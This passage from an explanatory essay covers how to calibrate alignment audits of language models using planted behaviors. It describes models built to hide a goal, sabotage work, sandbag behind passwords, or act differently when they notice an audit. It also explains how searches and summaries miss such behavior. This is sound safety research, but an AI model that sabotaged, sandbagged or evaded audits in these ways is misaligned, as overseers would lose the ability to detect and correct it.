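The training method mattered as much as the tools. Both groups of models had the same 14 behaviors, but averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning and 22.2% on models trained with transcripts and KTO. With batches of text completions, it found the behavior in 86.6% of runs on the first group. On the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that had tested its search only on the easier models would have greatly overestimated its detection rate on the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which group is more like the advanced models that auditors will face.

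### When repeated searches miss the same things

When some behaviors are harder to find than others, repeated failures to find a behavior are weaker evidence that it is absent than the average detection rate suggests. With chat only, the investigator found one behavior, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, but found another, agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 17 of 64. These two rates average 60%, the same as the tester's rate.

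Three runs would almost never all miss the first behavior, but they would all miss the second about 40% of the time. If the model is equally likely to have either one, the average is 20%. Starting from even odds that the model has one of the two behaviors, three failed runs therefore leave a 17% chance that it does, rather than 6%. Nearly all of that 17% is the chance that it has the second behavior, which the search is bad at finding.

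A second run helps more if it uses a different kind of search. With the Petri summaries, the investigator found the animal behavior in 37 of 64 runs and the agreeable one in 41. If runs are independent, two chat-only runs have a 46% chance of finding the agreeable behavior at least once, while one chat-only run and one with the Petri summaries have a 74% chance. The same change lowers the chance of finding the animal behavior only from 99.6% to 97%. A run with the Petri summaries is therefore a good use of a second attempt, even though they look like a poor tool in the table above.

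### Anthropic's auditing agents

An earlier set of controls used a single, harder target. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then asked four teams of people to find the goal. Three succeeded. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic had an agent look for the same goal. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations. It found the goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

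Four independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time. Anthropic pooled "many" runs and succeeded about as often, so either the runs tended to fail in the same way or the pooling didn't always pick out the right answer. Anthropic also developed the agent on this same task, which may have inflated both rates. Both rates describe one hidden goal in one model, so a company that applies them to a new model is assuming that any hidden goal there would be about as hard to find.

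The table shows how one failed search changes the probability that a model has the behavior, assuming the search has these detection rates and never gives a false alarm.

| Search and planted models | Detection rate | From 50% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Anthropic agent, hidden goal | 13% | 47% | 8.8% |
| Average across tools, hardest AuditBench group | 22.2% | 44% | 8.0% |
| Chat only, all AuditBench models | 35.5% | 39% | 6.7% |
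| Many Anthropic agents pooled, hidden goal | 42% | 37% | 6.1% |
| Batches of text completions, all AuditBench models | 58.0% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Batches of text completions, easiest AuditBench group | 86.6% | 12% | 1.5% |

A single failed run by the Anthropic agent barely lowers the probability that the model has the behavior. Pooling runs makes a failure about four times as informative on a logarithmic scale, but if the probability starts at 50%, a pooled failure still leaves it above one third.

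These investigators had to discover what the behavior was, while the email tester already knows what she's looking for. Anthropic built another agent for that easier task. It writes a test from a description of a behavior, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished models with the planted behavior from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors, which are also the ones a tester is most likely to be unsure about after a failed search. Anthropic reports that a third agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors, though a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

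### Testing for false alarms

AuditBench's investigator always gives ten guesses, and at least some of them are wrong. The judge knows which behavior was planted and can look for the guess that matches it, but someone auditing a real model has to check all ten. A good control therefore includes models without the behavior, to measure how often the search wrongly reports it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran such a test on a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two models without that training. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to read the reports and transcripts. He classified all five correctly.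 His confidence that a model was a saboteur was above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two.

The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two and almost always recorded it in its notes on individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it. Several models, including the benign ones, also misbehaved in minor ways, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish. Reading only the summary is therefore a different search from reading the worst transcripts, and it has a lower detection rate.

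Three successes out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 29%. The saboteurs also made no effort to avoid detection. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model that only did slightly worse work, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, would be much harder to catch.

A false alarm can be as confident as a correct finding, so a researcher who has only the report may have no sign that anything is wrong. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested a method that adds a small trained component to a model so that the model describes its own hidden behavior. Across seven planted behaviors and one control model without any, the share of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero. Where no reports were correct, more than 95% described some other behavior.

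### Models that hide a capability

Controls for hidden capabilities have a longer history. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers can use the password to measure what the model can do, then test whether a method recovers that performance without it. These models stand in for models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test.

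Training the locked model on correct answers recovered most of the hidden performance, often from a single example on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, and from a few hundred examples on multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement learning, used when the researchers could recognize a correct answer but had none to train on, worked only if the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. In a toy task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later, so a lock added by brief extra training may be unusually easy to remove.

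Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist jailbreaks, and they say the models seem poorly suited to evaluating searches over prompts. A prompt search that unlocked one of them would be weak evidence of how often it would detect a behavior in other models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) made the task adversarial. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team made five models, two that underperformed unless they received a password and three that didn't. It also gave some models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without training any of them. It flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three of the others, so in this small sample a flag was, if anything, evidence against sandbagging.

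The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question recovered the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Training was therefore more useful for finding out what a model can do than for finding out whether it was underperforming on purpose. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit from than models that sandbag of their own accord.

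More recent methods work on a model's internal activations. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), one of them recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance of two password-locked Mistral models, but only 44% of a locked Gemma model's. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that tools that detect sandbagging from activations also struggle to generalize from one kind of deception to another.

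These results led to stricter requirements for the controls themselves. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained a model that looks for security flaws in code to report the easy ones and keep quiet about the hard ones. They chose the hard flaws from categories that a weaker model, standing in for the human overseer, nearly always misses. They want such a model to meet three conditions:

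- It underperforms only where the overseer would also fail, since failing everywhere would be easy to notice.
- It continues to withhold the answer when someone tries to elicit it. Otherwise a success shows mainly that the control was weak.
- It still knows the answer. If training destroyed the capability, a search that fails to recover it hasn't missed anything.

They check the last condition by looking for the correct flaw in the model's private reasoning, which the people trying to elicit the answer can't see. Of the models they compared, only theirs fully met the first and last conditions and resisted prompting. It also resisted some kinds of further training, but they don't claim it would withstand stronger methods.

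The last condition also applies to propensities. Training a model to deny a behavior could make the behavior rarer. If the email tester's programmer trains his copies to deny that they give false confirmations, he should then measure the trigger's rate again, because a failed search on a copy that has lost its trigger would wrongly lower the detection rate.

### How planted behaviors differ from natural ones

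Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a behavior changes a small part of a model's internal representations in ways that interpretability tools can read, while a behavior that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Planting a behavior can also leave accidental marks. In the first version of AuditBench, about 11% of the KTO training pairs wrongly contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Many of the models then ended their answers with an invented user reply, which Sheshadri and colleagues found in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. An investigator could have noticed the invented replies and wasted time on them without finding the planted behavior.

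*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that interpretability results on models with planted behaviors depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the models. If the effect is unpredictable, a company can't correct for it by subtracting a few points from its detection rate.

Planted behaviors may also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench trained its models to conceal theirs, while nobody trains an email assistant to conceal that it falsely says "Sent." But natural behaviors can be hard to find too, because the trigger may be an odd combination of circumstances that no programmer would think to plant, such as the pasted log, the late train and the demand for one word.

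The most serious limitation is that a control measures detection only for the kinds of behavior that someone thought to plant. Suppose all 20 of the programmer's triggers are in English and the colleagues search only in English. They find 60% of these triggers but would find none in Portuguese. If half of the assistant's possible triggers are in Portuguese, the probability that three searches all fail when a trigger exists is $(0.4^3+1)/2=0.53$. Starting from even odds, the chance that the assistant has a trigger after three failures is then 35% rather than 6%. Planting more English triggers would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not reveal the problem.

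To account for models that recognize tests, Treutlein and colleagues suggest training saboteurs that notice when a conversation is an audit. A developer could go further and plant a behavior that appears only when the model is confident that it is talking to a real user. The search would probably find the behavior less often than without that condition, and the drop in the detection rate would measure how much the search depends on the model not noticing the audit.

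### Controls closer to the real case

The tester can improve her control with existing technology. She can ask several people who speak different languages to write the triggers, without telling them how her colleagues search. Some triggers should work half the time and others only 5% of the time, and she should report their detection rates separately. A few copies should have a harmless oddity instead of a trigger, like the decoys in the sandbagging game. The programmer should plant the triggers using more than one training method, and if the detection rate varies greatly between methods, the tester should report the range.

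The actual product also has a trigger that nobody planted, an earlier confirmation followed by a demand for a brief one. She could ask ten people who don't know about this pattern to each spend a day looking for false confirmations from the assistant, then count how many find it. If only two do, 60% is probably too high for triggers like this one. One trigger can't give a general detection rate, and this one may be easier to find than most, since her own search found it.

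Old failures can supply more such controls. A company could run its current search on an earlier version of its assistant and check whether it finds the problems customers reported, using an investigator model that hasn't been given those reports. The WeirdChat catalog lists over 1,300 patterns that nobody planted, found in six open models. A researcher could run a different search on the same models and count how many of the listed patterns it finds. An investigator model whose training data included the catalog would have an unfair advantage.

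Comparing two independent searches of the same model also gives an estimate of each one's detection rate. Suppose the first search finds ten triggers and the second finds eight, with four in common. The second search found four of the first one's ten, which suggests a detection rate of 40%, and the first found four of the second one's eight, which suggests 50%. Both estimates are probably too high, because triggers that are easy for one search to find tend to be easy for the other, and triggers that both searches miss are left out of the calculation.
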